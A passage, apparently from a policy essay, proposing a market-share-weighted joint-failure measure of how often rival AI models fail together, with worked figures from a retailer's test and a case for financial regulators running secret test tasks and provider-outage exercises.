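None of these measures would show how far rival models fail together. DORA's registers could show supervisors which banks depend on which suppliers, and Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's to track exposure to frontier AI across its market. Both would measure concentration. To measure correlation as well, someone would have to run the leading models on the same realistic tasks and combine the results with their market shares. One useful summary would be the chance that two randomly chosen deployers both fail on the same task:

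joint failure = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ sⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the share of deployers using model i, and qᵢⱼ is the chance that models i and j both fail. The expression equals the failure rate times the Herfindahl index if every model fails at the same rate, copies of the same model always fail together, and different models never do. In practice, different prompts and harnesses make copies less alike, so treating them as identical gives an upper limit.

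Based on the figures from the retailer's test, a market that used only the retailer's current model would have a joint failure rate of 2%. Splitting the market evenly between that model and its best-known rival would lower the rate to 1.45%. A supervisor who assumed that the two models failed independently would expect 1.02%. An even split with the smaller laboratory's model would lower the rate to 1.37%, only slightly better than the split with the rival, because the smaller laboratory's users would fail more often. The model that gives one retailer the best second opinion therefore isn't necessarily much better for the market than the alternatives.

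Financial regulators are probably best placed to begin, because they already collect the registers and can ask banks for test cases. They would have to keep the tasks secret so that providers couldn't train on them, and update them as agents took on new work. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which models share a weakness. Regulators would learn little about rare disasters from an average over ordinary tasks, so they would need separate exercises in which they asked every bank what it would do if a major provider went offline.
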